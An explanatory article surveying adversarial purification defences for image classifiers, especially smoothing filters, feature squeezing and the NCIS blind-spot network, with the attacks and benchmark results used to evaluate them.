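# Using smoothed copies of an input to purify adversarial examples in image classifiers

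## Adversarial examples and the idea of purifying them

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly to make an image classifier mislabel it. The alteration is usually too faint for a person to notice. Adversarial purification is a family of defences that try to remove the alteration from a suspect image, while keeping the object, before the image reaches the classifier. Some of these defences use a smoothed copy of the image, which has been blurred, filtered or reduced in size. They either replace the suspect image with the smoothed copy or use the copy as a reference and steer the image towards it.

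### Images, classifiers and perturbations

A computer stores a colour image as an array of numbers, three for each pixel, which give the strength of red, green and blue. Each is a whole number from 0 to 255, and most software divides it by 255 to get a value between 0 and 1. Nearly every paper in this field reports results on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each photograph measures 32 by 32 pixels, so it is a list of 3,072 numbers.

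A neural network turns that list into a label in two stages. *ZeroPur* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) writes the first stage as an embedding function f and the second as a decision function g. The embedding f(x) of an image x is a vector of features, typically a few hundred numbers or more. After training, images of similar objects tend to have embeddings that lie close together. The decision function picks a class from the embedding, so the predicted label is g(f(x)).

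Training needs a measure of error, the classification loss ℓ. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class: close to zero when the classifier is right and confident, large when it is wrong. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the network. An attacker leaves the network alone and raises the loss by adjusting the image:

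maximise ℓ(g(f(x + δ)), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here y is the correct label, δ is the perturbation, ε is the perturbation budget, and ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single number in the array. With a budget of 8/255, no colour value may move by more than 8 of its 255 steps. A red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, a shift of up to about 3% of the full range in either direction. But the attacker may shift all 3,072 numbers at once, and these small changes cause a misclassification because they are coordinated. On ImageNet, a collection of much larger photographs in a thousand classes, papers usually set the budget at 4/255. Some papers instead limit the overall length of the perturbation (the ℓ2 norm), and results under the two kinds of limit are not comparable.

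Liu and colleagues describe the perturbation's effect inside the network as a displacement, f(x + δ) = f(x) + e(δ), where e(δ) is the distance and direction the perturbation moves the embedding. Their layer-by-layer derivation of e(δ) shows how each layer passes on the deviation it receives. They conclude that the perturbation grows as it passes through the layers, but whether it does depends on the network. In a successful attack, e(δ) ends up large enough that g picks another class. A purifier has to cancel enough of e(δ) to bring the embedding back into the right region, which is easier than cancelling all of it.

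### How attacks search, and what researchers measure

Nobody can solve the maximisation exactly for a real network, so attacks approximate it. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put forward as the strongest attack that uses only gradients, first computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each colour value. It then moves every value one small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls back any value that has left the budget, and repeats:

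xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇ℓ(g(f(xₜ)), y))]

The step size is α, the gradient ∇ is taken with respect to the image, and Π is the pull-back.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces AutoAttack, which combines four attacks. An image counts as correctly classified only if the classifier labels it correctly under all four. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that halve their step size when progress stalls, each with a different loss. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that flips the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries up to 5,000 changes per image and keeps those that help the attack.

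Croce and Hein built the AutoAttack ensemble because plain PGD can fail for numerical reasons. When a classifier's confidence in its answer is close to 100%, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero, which leaves PGD no direction to follow and makes the classifier look robust. When they divided the outputs of one published CIFAR-10 model by a constant, which doesn't change its predicted labels, the same PGD attack began to work. Across more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. Croce and Hein offer it as a minimal test for new defences and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack. Purification papers often use the name AutoAttack for less than the full ensemble. According to Liu and colleagues, most of these papers, including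 their own, use a version for randomised defences that keeps only the two PGD variants.

Defences are evaluated on standard accuracy and robust accuracy. Standard accuracy is the share of unattacked images that the classifier labels correctly with the defence running. Robust accuracy is the same share for attacked images, under a stated attack and budget. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) explains that standard accuracy is reported alongside robust accuracy to show any harm the purifier does to clean images. A purifier that turned every image the same uniform grey would remove every perturbation, but the classifier could no longer tell the images apart.

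Robust accuracy is how often a classifier classifies inputs correctly under the worst perturbation within the budget. An actual attack may not find the worst one, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, as Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) point out in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. A better attack can lower the measured value, but we can't tell from that value alone by how much.

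### Training against attacks, or cleaning them off

Adversarial training tackles the problem inside the network. At every training step the trainer runs an attack such as PGD against the network as it stands, then adjusts the weights so that the network labels the attacked images correctly. With θ for the weights, Mądry and colleagues write this as one problem nested in another:

minimise over θ the average of [max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ℓ(x + δ, y; θ)]

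Their larger CIFAR-10 network had a standard accuracy of 95.2% after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. The adversarially trained version had an accuracy of 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. Later networks do better, and the adversarially trained ones listed for CIFAR-10 in *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) score between 61% and 67% under AutoAttack. The loss of standard accuracy persists, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still describes it as a common trade-off. Adversarial training is also slow, because every training step includes an attack, and the resulting network tends to be weaker against kinds of perturbation not used in training.

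Purification changes the image and leaves the classifier as it is. With a purifier P, the predicted label becomes g(f(P(x))). The attraction, according to *Fragile by Design* (2025), is that the same purifier can be used with different models without retraining any of them. The extra computation happens during use rather than training, since every image must be purified. In practice, the purifier also cannot detect which images an attacker has altered, so it treats clean ones the same way and may damage some of them.

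Despite the name, purifying an adversarial image usually does not recover the original image. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) mapped how purifiers respond to small local changes and found that they often weaken or redirect a perturbation but seldom restore the original response. Weakening or redirecting the perturbation can still be enough for correct classification.

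Purifiers fall into three families, depending on where their information about clean images comes from. The first family uses a generative model, a network that has learnt to produce natural images. The leading purifiers in this family use diffusion models. They add random noise to the suspect image until the noise hides the perturbation, then run the diffusion model to remove the noise. Heavier noise hides more of the perturbation but also more of the picture, so the restored image may belong to a different class. These purifiers can be very slow. Nguyen and colleagues timed one earlier method at 47 seconds per ImageNet image on a single high-end processor, and their own at about one second.

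Other purifiers train an auxiliary function to score how clean an image is, then alter the image to improve its score. AID-Purifier, for instance, trains a small network to tell attacked images from clean ones. SOAP trains the classifier itself on a side task, which is to give the same output for two differently altered versions of one image. At test time, it changes the suspect image until the two outputs agree.

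Methods in the third family require no training. Examples include a plain blur and ZeroPur, which needs only the classifier and a blurring filter. *Divide and Conquer* (2025) also describes diffusion purifiers as needing no training because they can use a ready-made diffusion model, although that model had to be trained on a great many images. Methods that require no training can still be slow. Croce and colleagues timed two defences of this kind and found that one took 8 times as long as the classifier alone and the other took 46 times as long.

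A purifier without any training still needs some evidence about which way to correct the image, and one of those two defences has none. It alters each image to make the classifier more confident in the label it has already chosen, which does not correct a label that an attacker has changed. Its reported robust accuracy was 79.2%, but Croce and colleagues measured 66.6% both with and without the defence, using an attack that depends only on the classifier's labels and not on its confidence.

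### What the attacker knows

That result depended on the choice of attack, as does almost every number reported in this field. A purifier-blind attack maximises the loss of the classifier alone, ℓ(g(f(x + δ)), y), and the evaluator then passes the finished image through the purifier. Papers also call this a "transfer" or "grey-box" attack. An adaptive attack aims to maximise the loss of the whole defence, ℓ(g(f(P(x + δ))), y).

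Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network illustrates the difference, although it involves no purifier. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images and fell to 50.0% under seven steps of PGD computed on the network itself. When they computed the same attack on an ordinarily trained copy, the robust network's accuracy on the resulting images was 86.0%. A perturbation tuned to one system can lose most of its effect on another, including the same classifier with a purifier in front of it.

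Croce and colleagues, for example, put AID-Purifier in front of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier whose robust accuracy was 49.3% on its own. With the purifier, accuracy rose to 56.0% under an attack that ignored the purifier but fell to 43.8% under an adaptive attack, so the purifier had made the classifier easier to fool. SOAP's robust accuracy fell further, from the 51.02% reported in its paper against a one-step attack computed on the classifier alone to 3.7% against an attack that used the intermediate images of the purification process.

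AutoAttack's reputation is of little help here because the method is designed for direct attacks. When it fails to fool the bare classifier, it returns the original image unchanged. If that classifier is already robust, most of the "attacked" images that reach the purifier are clean. Croce and colleagues also note that AutoAttack does not push an image further once its label has flipped. An image just over the boundary is presumably easy to push back. Both effects may contribute substantially to a high purifier-blind AutoAttack score.

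Some adaptive attacks are also much weaker than others, so a purifier's robust accuracy is hard to interpret unless the attack is named. Nguyen and colleagues list three results for the same diffusion purifier, with the same CIFAR-10 classifier and the same budget of 8/255. The robust accuracy is 81.45% under BPDA, which computes gradients as if the purifier left the image unchanged. It is 63.06% under AutoAttack and 46.84% under a PGD attack that averages its gradients over the defence's random choices.

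No independent benchmark covers most purifiers, so their scores come largely from the papers that propose them. RobustBench, the public leaderboard from which *VanillaBench* (2026) draws 98 robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, tests its entries with AutoAttack. But it excludes randomised defences and those that run an optimisation on each image, and most purifiers fall into at least one of these groups.

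Purifier-blind results measure only how the defence fares against an attacker who does not know about it. Whether that is realistic depends on how long the purifier stays secret. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) considers AI agents that read web-shop pages as images, where the owner of a page might learn which transformation the agent applies. With JPEG compression as the purifier, accuracy on 60 attacked pages was 40.0% when the attacker did not know about it and 8.3% when the attacker did. The sample is small and the task is not plain classification, but the intervals around the two figures do not overlap.

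### The blurred copy as a guide

The idea behind smoothed references is that blurring damages the perturbation more than it damages the object. An attack on an ordinary classifier tends to produce fine-grained changes that alternate up and down between neighbouring pixels, while the outline of a dog or a truck runs across many pixels. A blur replaces each value with an average over its neighbourhood, so much of the fine pattern cancels and the outline survives in a softer form. A classifier trained on sharp photographs may well mislabel the blurred copy. But if the copy's embedding is closer to the clean image's embedding than the attacked image's is, the step from the attacked image to the copy points roughly towards the clean image. Liu and colleagues use this direction but do not accept the copy itself as the answer. The direction becomes less reliable as the blur's effect on the object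 approaches its effect on the perturbation, and an attacker who knows about the blur can try to make the two effects more similar.

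## What smoothing removes from a perturbation and what it leaves

How much of a perturbation a blur removes depends on the filter and on how the perturbation varies from pixel to pixel. A blur can remove all of a pattern that flips sign at every pixel, but it leaves a slight tint over the whole image unchanged.

### Three smoothing filters

The Gaussian filter replaces each colour value with a weighted average of the values around it. The weights form a K by K pixel grid called the kernel. They fall off with distance d from the centre in proportion to exp(−d²/2σ²) and add up to 1, so overall brightness stays the same. The width of the blur is σ, and K only sets where the kernel stops. *NCIS* (Cha, Ko and colleagues, 2024) sets σ = (K − 1)/6, because nearly all of a Gaussian curve's weight lies within a span of 6σ. Its 5 by 5 kernel therefore has a σ of about 0.67. *NCIS* applies this mild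 blur several times in a row. Repeating a Gaussian blur n times is roughly the same as blurring once with a σ √n times larger, so seven passes amount to a σ of about 1.8.

The median filter sorts the values in a small window and keeps the middle one. This removes a single stray pixel but leaves a straight edge sharp, because most of the window around a pixel beside the edge lies on that pixel's side.

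Total variation minimisation solves a small optimisation problem for each image. The total variation TV of an image is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. Given an image x, the method looks for an image z that stays close to x but varies less:

minimise over z: ‖z − x‖² + λ · TV(z)

A rise in pixel value from 50 to 150 adds 100 to the total variation whether it happens in one pixel or over ten, so a sharp edge adds no more than a gradual one of the same height. A pattern that goes up and down adds to the total with every swing. The smoothed image therefore tends to have flat areas with sharp borders, and a larger λ makes it flatter.

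### How a linear filter acts on a perturbation

Spatial frequency is the number of times a pattern of light and dark repeats across an image. Fur and gravel have high frequencies, while a clear sky that darkens towards the top has a low one. The shortest possible cycle takes two pixels, so a CIFAR-10 image 32 pixels wide can hold up to 16 cycles across its width, and an ImageNet image 224 pixels wide can hold up to 112. Any image is a sum of waves of different frequencies, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). The Gaussian filter is a low-pass filter, which means it weakens the high frequencies and keeps the low ones.

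It is also linear. Filtering a sum gives the same result as filtering the parts and adding them, so for an image x, a perturbation δ and a Gaussian filter G,

G(x + δ) = G(x) + G(δ)

Blurring with a kernel G is linear, so blurring an attacked image x + δ gives exactly G(x) + G(δ), for any image x and any attack δ. If the kernel's weighted average of δ is close to zero around every pixel, the blurred attacked image is almost the same as the blurred clean one. The median filter and total variation minimisation are not linear, so their effect on a perturbation depends on the image underneath it.

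A small kernel shows what survives:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |

Consider a 3×3 smoothing kernel with weights of 4 at the centre, 2 at each side neighbour and 1 at each corner, all divided by 16. Its σ is about 0.7, close to that of Cha and colleagues' filter. If the perturbation is a checkerboard of +8 and −8, the side neighbours of a +8 pixel have the opposite sign and the corners have the same sign, so smoothing gives 8 × (4 − 8 + 4)/16 = 0. If the perturbation is vertical stripes two pixels wide, the pixel's own column has a total weight of 8, and the columns on either side have a weight of 4 each and opposite signs, so smoothing gives 8 × (8 + 4 − 4)/16 = 4. A uniform shift of 8 is unchanged.

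The same arithmetic applies to other patterns and to repeated passes. The table gives the peak value for the waves and the root-mean-square value for random signs.

| Perturbation of size 8 | After one pass | After seven passes |
|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | 0 | 0 |
| Independent random sign at each pixel | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Stripes two pixels wide | 4.0 | 0.06 |
| Wave repeating every 8 pixels | 6.8 | 2.6 |
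| Wave repeating every 32 pixels | 7.9 | 7.5 |
| Uniform shift | 8.0 | 8.0 |

A wave that repeats every 32 pixels fits once across a CIFAR-10 image. Seven smoothing passes leave 93% of it but remove most of the image's fine detail.

A 3 by 3 median filter can do worse than the Gaussian here. If the checkerboard lies on a flat grey area, five of the nine values in each window match the centre, so the median equals the centre and the filter leaves the checkerboard unchanged.

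### The evidence that perturbations average out

Cha and colleagues checked whether real perturbations have a local average near zero. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet images with PGD at budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 out of 255, then subtracted the clean image from each of the 5,000 results. They cut 100 random square patches from each difference image, for a total of half a million. For each patch, they computed the mean and the skewness, which measures how lopsided the values are. The means clustered near zero for all the patch sizes they tried, and the distributions were close to symmetric.

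From this they conclude that G(δ) is close to zero. The measurement is not quite enough to show this, because a patch mean gives every pixel equal weight, while the centre pixel in their 5 by 5 kernel carries about 36% of the weight, against 4% in a plain average. A symmetric distribution also describes only which values occur in a patch, not where they occur. For example, the two-pixel stripes have a zero mean over any 4 by 4 patch and a perfectly symmetric distribution, yet half their strength survives one pass. Repeated smoothing makes up for much of this. When Cha and colleagues repeatedly blurred clean and attacked images, the two kinds ended up at almost the same distance from the clean original.

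The main version of the analysis also covers only PGD. Other attacks may leave patterns that cancel less well. Against DI2-FGSM, which randomly transforms the image at each attack step, iterated blurring keeps only about half as much accuracy as it does against PGD.

### Are perturbations really high-frequency?

The frequency content of an adversarial perturbation depends on how the classifier was trained, although many defences assume that perturbations are high-frequency noise. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, ran PGD on every test image for several classifiers and averaged the frequency content of the perturbations that succeeded. Against an ordinarily trained classifier, the perturbations were spread about evenly over all frequencies. Photographs have most of their strength in the low frequencies, so these perturbations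 are large relative to the photograph only at high frequencies, which are the ones a blur removes. Against an adversarially trained classifier, the perturbations shifted towards low frequencies and had a spectrum much like that of natural images, so a blur would remove less of them.

Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain*, measured the damage to amplitude and phase separately, across several classifiers, attacks and perturbation budgets. Both tended to be damaged more at higher frequencies. The low-frequency amplitudes hardly changed, but the phases changed at every frequency, including the lowest. Even a heavy blur keeps the lowest frequencies, so it leaves some of the attacker's changes to phase, which carries much of the information about shape and position. *MANI-Pure* (2025) also reports that perturbations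 are concentrated in the high frequencies, with marked differences between attacks.

Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, dispute the claim that adversarial perturbations are generally high-frequency. They computed which frequencies in a perturbation most affect a classifier's output. High frequencies mattered most for ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 classifiers, but low to middle frequencies mattered most for ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of it. The pattern held for a second network design and after they shrank the ImageNet images, so they attribute it to the dataset rather than to image size. They also object to concluding that a perturbation was high-frequency because blurring restores the correct label. Nobody can run the opposite test, because removing the low frequencies removes most of what identifies the object.

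This objection seems right to me as far as the inference goes, though it leaves Cha and colleagues' ImageNet patches standing.

A wave that repeats every eight pixels has a low to middle frequency in an image 224 pixels wide, but it averages to zero over a patch eight pixels across. According to the table above, seven passes of a mild blur would reduce its amplitude to a third of the original.

*A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found that the frequency content of a perturbation depends on the frequencies the classifier relies on, as well as on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, perturbations stayed harmful after either a low-pass or a high-pass filter. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) used wavelets, which split an image into frequency bands while keeping track of position. Across three datasets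 and four classifiers, the perturbations lay mainly in the upper part of the low-frequency bands, and no choice of wavelet separated them cleanly from the image.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, removed all frequencies above a cut-off from clean and attacked images, then raised the cut-off step by step. For ordinarily trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, accuracy on clean images kept rising, while accuracy on PGD images at 8/255 peaked at around 40% and then fell to zero. At low cut-offs the two accuracies were almost equal, because the blur had removed nearly all of the attack's effect along with most of the picture. No cut-off removed the perturbation and left the image recognisable.

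Vision transformers, which divide the image into patches and relate them to one another, did worse. When only low frequencies remained, their accuracy was already 10 to 20 points lower on attacked images than on clean ones. A blur that protects one classifier may therefore not protect another.

### Perturbations made smooth on purpose

All these measurements come from attacks with no constraint on the perturbation's shape. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) suggested that an attacker could evade denoising defences by using only low frequencies, which those defences mostly leave intact. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker tested this on ImageNet in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019). In one setting, they kept only the lowest 128 by 128 of a perturbation's 299 by 299 frequency components, about 18%. They computed the attack against an adversarially trained classifier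 alone, then put the preprocessors of the four best defences from a 2017 competition, including a median filter, in front of it. The preprocessors gave almost no extra protection.

This attack was purifier-blind. The attacker did not need to know which filter was used and only had to restrict the perturbation to low frequencies. However, people can see these perturbations at the competition's budget of 16/255, and the restricted attack did worse than the unrestricted one against an ordinarily trained classifier. The results also did not carry over to CIFAR-10, whose images Sharma and colleagues consider too small to have a rich range of frequencies.

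Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues (2019), in *SmoothFool*, let the attacker choose how smooth the perturbation should be. Their method starts from DeepFool, an older attack that finds roughly the smallest change that carries an image x across the nearest boundary between classes, to a point x_p. Close to that point they treat the boundary as flat and write w for the direction at right angles to it. They blur w with a Gaussian filter g and move the image along the blurred direction until it reaches the boundary:

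r = [wᵀ(x_p − x) / wᵀ(g ∗ w)] · (g ∗ w)

Here r is the smooth perturbation and g ∗ w is the blurred direction. Because real boundaries curve, the method repeats the step until the label changes. The denominator shrinks as the blur removes more of w, so a smoother perturbation has to be larger.

On CIFAR-10, the attack fooled the classifiers on every image up to a σ of 8.4, and on half of the images at a σ of 32.8. The larger σ is about the width of the image, so the perturbation is close to a constant added to each colour channel, which blurring does not reduce (last row of the table). On ImageNet, the attack always succeeded up to a σ of 19.3.

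Dabouei and colleagues also tested their adversarial images against defences that were not used in creating them. Against HGD, a trained denoiser, two ordinary attacks succeeded on 9.3% and 11.2% of CIFAR-10 images, while smooth perturbations with a σ of 5 succeeded on 66.2%. Some of that gain may come from larger perturbations, since the method sets no fixed limit on their size. They write that smooth perturbations with a σ of 2 are 1.8 times the size of DeepFool's, but their measurements on CIFAR-10 show a factor of about eight. The average ℓ2 norm there is 1.60, which is a typical change of about 7/255 per colour value. These perturbations are therefore roughly as large as the usual CIFAR-10 limit allows, although changes to individual values may exceed it.

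Low-frequency attacks on CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to text descriptions, face a similar penalty. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, found that these attacks needed a budget of about 16/255 to do as much damage as high-frequency attacks did at 2/255, and that they left visible wavy marks. But *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) confined PGD to one band at a time on other models that combine vision and language, and found both low-frequency and high-frequency attacks highly effective at 8/255. The penalty evidently varies with the model and with where the experimenter draws the line between bands. Attackers can also produce smooth perturbations without filtering. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) alters the compressed code from which a generative model draws the image, and the resulting changes are mostly low-frequency.

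A perturbation can also be smooth in a way that makes it harder to see but doesn't help it survive a blur. In *Smooth Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019) made perturbations that are smooth where the image is smooth and sharp where it has edges. They linked neighbouring pixels of similar colour and averaged the perturbation along those links at each step of the attack. Adding this to the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest successful perturbation, cut the average ℓ2 distortion on one ImageNet classifier from 4.91 to 3.00, with success unchanged at 99%. However, a plain ℓ2 version of PGD always succeeded with a lower distortion of 1.80.

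Zhang and colleagues then placed a bilateral filter, which averages only nearby pixels of similar colour, in front of the classifier. The smoothed attack succeeded on 68% of images and the ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack on 82%. The smoothed perturbations were smaller, which may explain the difference, but the test provides no evidence that following the image's edges helps a perturbation survive filtering.

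The choice of budget affects smoothness too. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, varied p, which sets how the norm combines the changes to individual pixels. At p = 1 the norm is the sum of their absolute sizes, and at p = 2 it is the ℓ2 length. Two of their three smoothness scores measure how much a perturbation changes under a Gaussian or low-pass filter, which is close to measuring how much a smoothing purifier would remove. For each p, they set the attack strength so that accuracy fell to a third of its normal value. Smoothness rose with p and levelled off at about p = 1.4. Values of p between 1.3 and 1.5 gave the best compromise between making perturbations smooth and confining them to few pixels. The study stops at p = 2, so it does not cover the per-pixel budgets used in most purification tests.

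### What the filter costs the clean image

A linear filter smooths fine detail in the photograph just as it smooths fine detail in the perturbation. At a sharp edge where the brightness jumps from 0 to 100, one pass of the 3 by 3 kernel changes the two pixels beside the edge to 25 and 75. Each moves by 25 steps, about three times the budget of an 8/255 attack. The change is harmless to a human viewer, but a classifier may depend on the lost detail. Yin and colleagues trained ImageNet classifiers on images containing only high frequencies, which look almost blank to people, and the classifiers still reached 50% accuracy.

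Retraining the classifier on filtered images recovers part of the accuracy lost to filtering. When Yin and colleagues applied a low-pass filter during both training and testing, standard accuracy fell from 96.3% to 92.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.2% to 70.8% on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 filter kept just under half of the frequency range in each direction, and the ImageNet filter kept about a fifth. The benefit of retraining is clearest on images with added Gaussian blur, where the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier scored 72.7% and the one trained with the filter scored 89.3%.

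Purification lowers accuracy more when the classifier is left unmodified. In Cha and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, seven passes of the 5 by 5 Gaussian filter lowered an unmodified classifier's standard accuracy from 78.3% to 63.3%. Total variation minimisation lowered it less, to 69.8%, as one would expect of a method that preserves edges.

Smoothing may change the embedding of a clean image less than these accuracies suggest. Nie and colleagues compared CLIP's embeddings of 1,000 ImageNet images before and after low-pass filters of increasing strength. The embeddings of clean images and of images with random noise drifted gradually. Those of attacked images moved abruptly once the filters removed the middle and high frequencies, even when the attack's budget was only 1/255.

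## Classifying the smoothed image and restoring its detail

The simplest use of a smoothed copy is to classify it in place of the input. This takes almost no computation, but it lowers standard accuracy. Early work either kept the original image and used the copy only as a check, or retrained the classifier on altered images. A later method, NCIS, is meant to restore the lost detail before classification.

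### Feature squeezing

*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) uses simplified copies of an input to detect attacks. The classifier labels both the input and the copy, and a large disagreement suggests that someone has tampered with the input. Its squeezers, the operations that make the copies, reduce the number of colour levels, apply a median filter, or apply non-local means, which averages similar patches even when they are some distance apart.

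For each image the classifier gives a list of probabilities, one per class. The score is the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists:

score = ‖p(x) − p(s(x))‖₁

Here p(x) is the list for the input and s(x) is the squeezed copy. The score is 0 when the lists match and 2 when the classifier is certain of one class for the input and a different class for the copy. With several squeezers, the detector takes the largest score. Xu and colleagues set the alarm threshold using only clean images, so that no more than 5% of them exceeded it.

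On ImageNet, Xu and colleagues' best combination of three squeezers detected 85.9% of successful attacks and wrongly flagged 8.3% of held-out clean images. It detected more than 90% of the Carlini–Wagner examples, but only 64% of those made with BIM, which is PGD without a random starting point. BIM's budget in that test was about 1/255, far below the budgets now in use. Its perturbations were still larger overall than those of the Carlini–Wagner attack, and Xu and colleagues suspect that their squeezers work well only against very small perturbations.

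They also advised against using a squeezer alone. Suppose the squeezer turns every pixel black or white, whichever is nearer. An attacker can then set each pixel just above or just below middle grey. A person would see a plain grey square, but the squeezed copy can be any black-and-white picture the attacker likes. Comparing the classifier's predictions for the original and the squeezed copy exposes this trick, but a defence that classifies only the copy lacks that protection.

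The comparison fails when the classifier gives the same wrong answer for the original and smoothed images. Warren He and colleagues added the detector's score to the quantity that the Carlini–Wagner attack minimises, so the attack searched for images with both a wrong label and a low score. When Xu and colleagues ran this attack on handwritten digits, it succeeded on 68% of images with no limit on the perturbation. After they clipped the perturbations to 0.3 of the full brightness range, it succeeded on 1%. This test is lenient, because an attack that searched within the limit from the start might do better. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) used stronger settings of existing attacks to get past the combined detector with little visible distortion.

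### Transforming the image and retraining the classifier

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, dropped the comparison and classified only the altered image. They tested five transformations on ImageNet and considered two the most promising. The first, a version of total variation minimisation, discards a random half of the pixels and builds the least variable image that fits the rest. The second, image quilting, matches each small patch of the image to a similar one in a database of a million patches from clean photographs, then stitches the matches together. The quilted image contains no pixels from the attacker, although the attacker still influences which patches the method picks.

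With these two transformations, an unmodified classifier correctly labelled only 30–40% of attacked images, when the most one could expect was 76%. This was partly because it had not been trained on transformed images. After Guo and colleagues retrained it on quilted images, the defence withstood 80–90% of attacks computed on the original network. When the attacker had the retrained network but didn't know about the transformation, accuracy fell to 31–48% with total variation minimisation and 31–40% with quilting, depending on the attack.

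Guo and colleagues wanted a defence that would hold even if the attacker knew about it, a requirement cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle. They expected a median filter to fail because an attacker can compute gradients through it. Total variation minimisation and quilting seemed safer because both make random choices and include steps that are hard to differentiate. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, overcame both obstacles and reduced accuracy to 0%.

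### Repeated smoothing

Cha and colleagues acknowledge that most researchers consider such transformations broken. They revive them as a defence against attacks that don't account for the purifier, starting with the repeated Gaussian filter.

Seven passes of the 5 by 5 filter raised the robust accuracy of ResNet-152, a standard ImageNet classifier, from 6.2% to 44.9% against PGD at 16/255. This budget is four times the usual one for ImageNet, and the gain is large for a method that needs no training. Accuracy on clean images was 63.3% after the same smoothing, so what remained of the perturbation still lowered accuracy by about 18 points, even though it hardly changed the smoothed image's distance from the original.

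### A network that cannot copy its input

Neural Contextual Iterative Smoothing (NCIS) adds a small neural network that restores the detail. The network trains only on clean images, with no attacks and no changes to the classifier. Its task seems trivial, because it has to output the image it receives:

minimise over θ the sum of ‖x − f(x; θ)‖² over the training images x

An ordinary denoising network achieves close to zero error on clean images by copying its input, but at test time it copies the perturbation just as accurately. Cha and colleagues confirmed this with DnCNN, a common denoiser, which reproduced attacked images almost perfectly.

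A blind-spot network can't simply copy a pixel from its input, because it computes each pixel's value from the surrounding pixels alone. It has to infer the value from context, as one might guess a missing letter from the rest of a word. The surrounding pixels predict an edge or a patch of fur well, but they predict an attacker's change to one particular pixel much less well.

The attacker has also changed the neighbouring pixels, and those changes reach the network. The method relies on their having little effect on a network that the attack did not target. Smooth perturbations are harder to remove because their value at one pixel can be predicted from the values nearby. The blind spot therefore offers little protection against them, and blurring is also least effective against them.

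Predicting one pixel at a time was slow and took a lot of memory, so Cha and colleagues made the network predict blocks of 2 by 2 pixels. They stack the four pixels of each block at a single grid point, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each becomes a grid of 112 by 112 points with twelve values each. The network hides one grid point, and therefore a whole block, at a time. In their measurements, this cut memory use from 2.13 to 0.60 gigabytes and more than halved the running time.

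A block is harder to guess than a pixel, and NCIS makes up for this by adding a smoothed copy of the image to the network's output:

N(x) = F(x) + G(x)

G is an 11 by 11 Gaussian filter, wider than the one used for plain smoothing, and F is the block-predicting network. Training makes N(x) as close as possible to x, so F learns to predict x − G(x), the detail that the blur removes. The filter should return nearly the same result for an attacked image x′ as for the clean image x. If F also predicts nearly the same detail, adding it to the blurred image gives a result close to x.

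This no longer works if F is replaced with an ordinary denoiser, because that network can learn to compute the lost detail exactly, as x′ − G(x′). Adding G(x′) then gives back x′, including the whole perturbation.

The sum is not strictly blind, because the Gaussian filter includes each pixel's own value, but that value has a weight of only about 6% in the 11 by 11 filter.

NCIS then repeats the step on its own output, making seven passes in all for ResNet-152. Because the network was trained on photographs rather than its own output, errors can build up over these passes. The version that predicts single pixels became unstable after a few passes when Cha and colleagues used it without the smoothed image. They chose the number of passes by averaging standard and robust accuracy on 1,000 training images, which gave seven for three classifiers and five for a fourth. They measured robust accuracy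 against PGD at 16/255, the same attack as in the main test, so the number of passes is tuned to that attack.

Cha and colleagues also removed the parts one at a time:

| Purifier, seven passes | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| Full NCIS | 69.1% | 48.1% |
| Block network without the smoothed image | 65.1% | 46.1% |
| Single-pixel network with the smoothed image | 66.5% | 21.4% |
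| Single-pixel network alone | 67.6% | 39.9% |
| 5 by 5 smoothing alone | 63.3% | 44.9% |
| 11 by 11 smoothing alone | 21.4% | 20.0% |

The wide filter is useless by itself because seven passes of it blur away most of the picture. Adding it helps the block network a little but cuts the single-pixel network's robust accuracy almost in half. Most of the benefit seems to come from hiding a whole block, though it isn't obvious why the two networks respond so differently.

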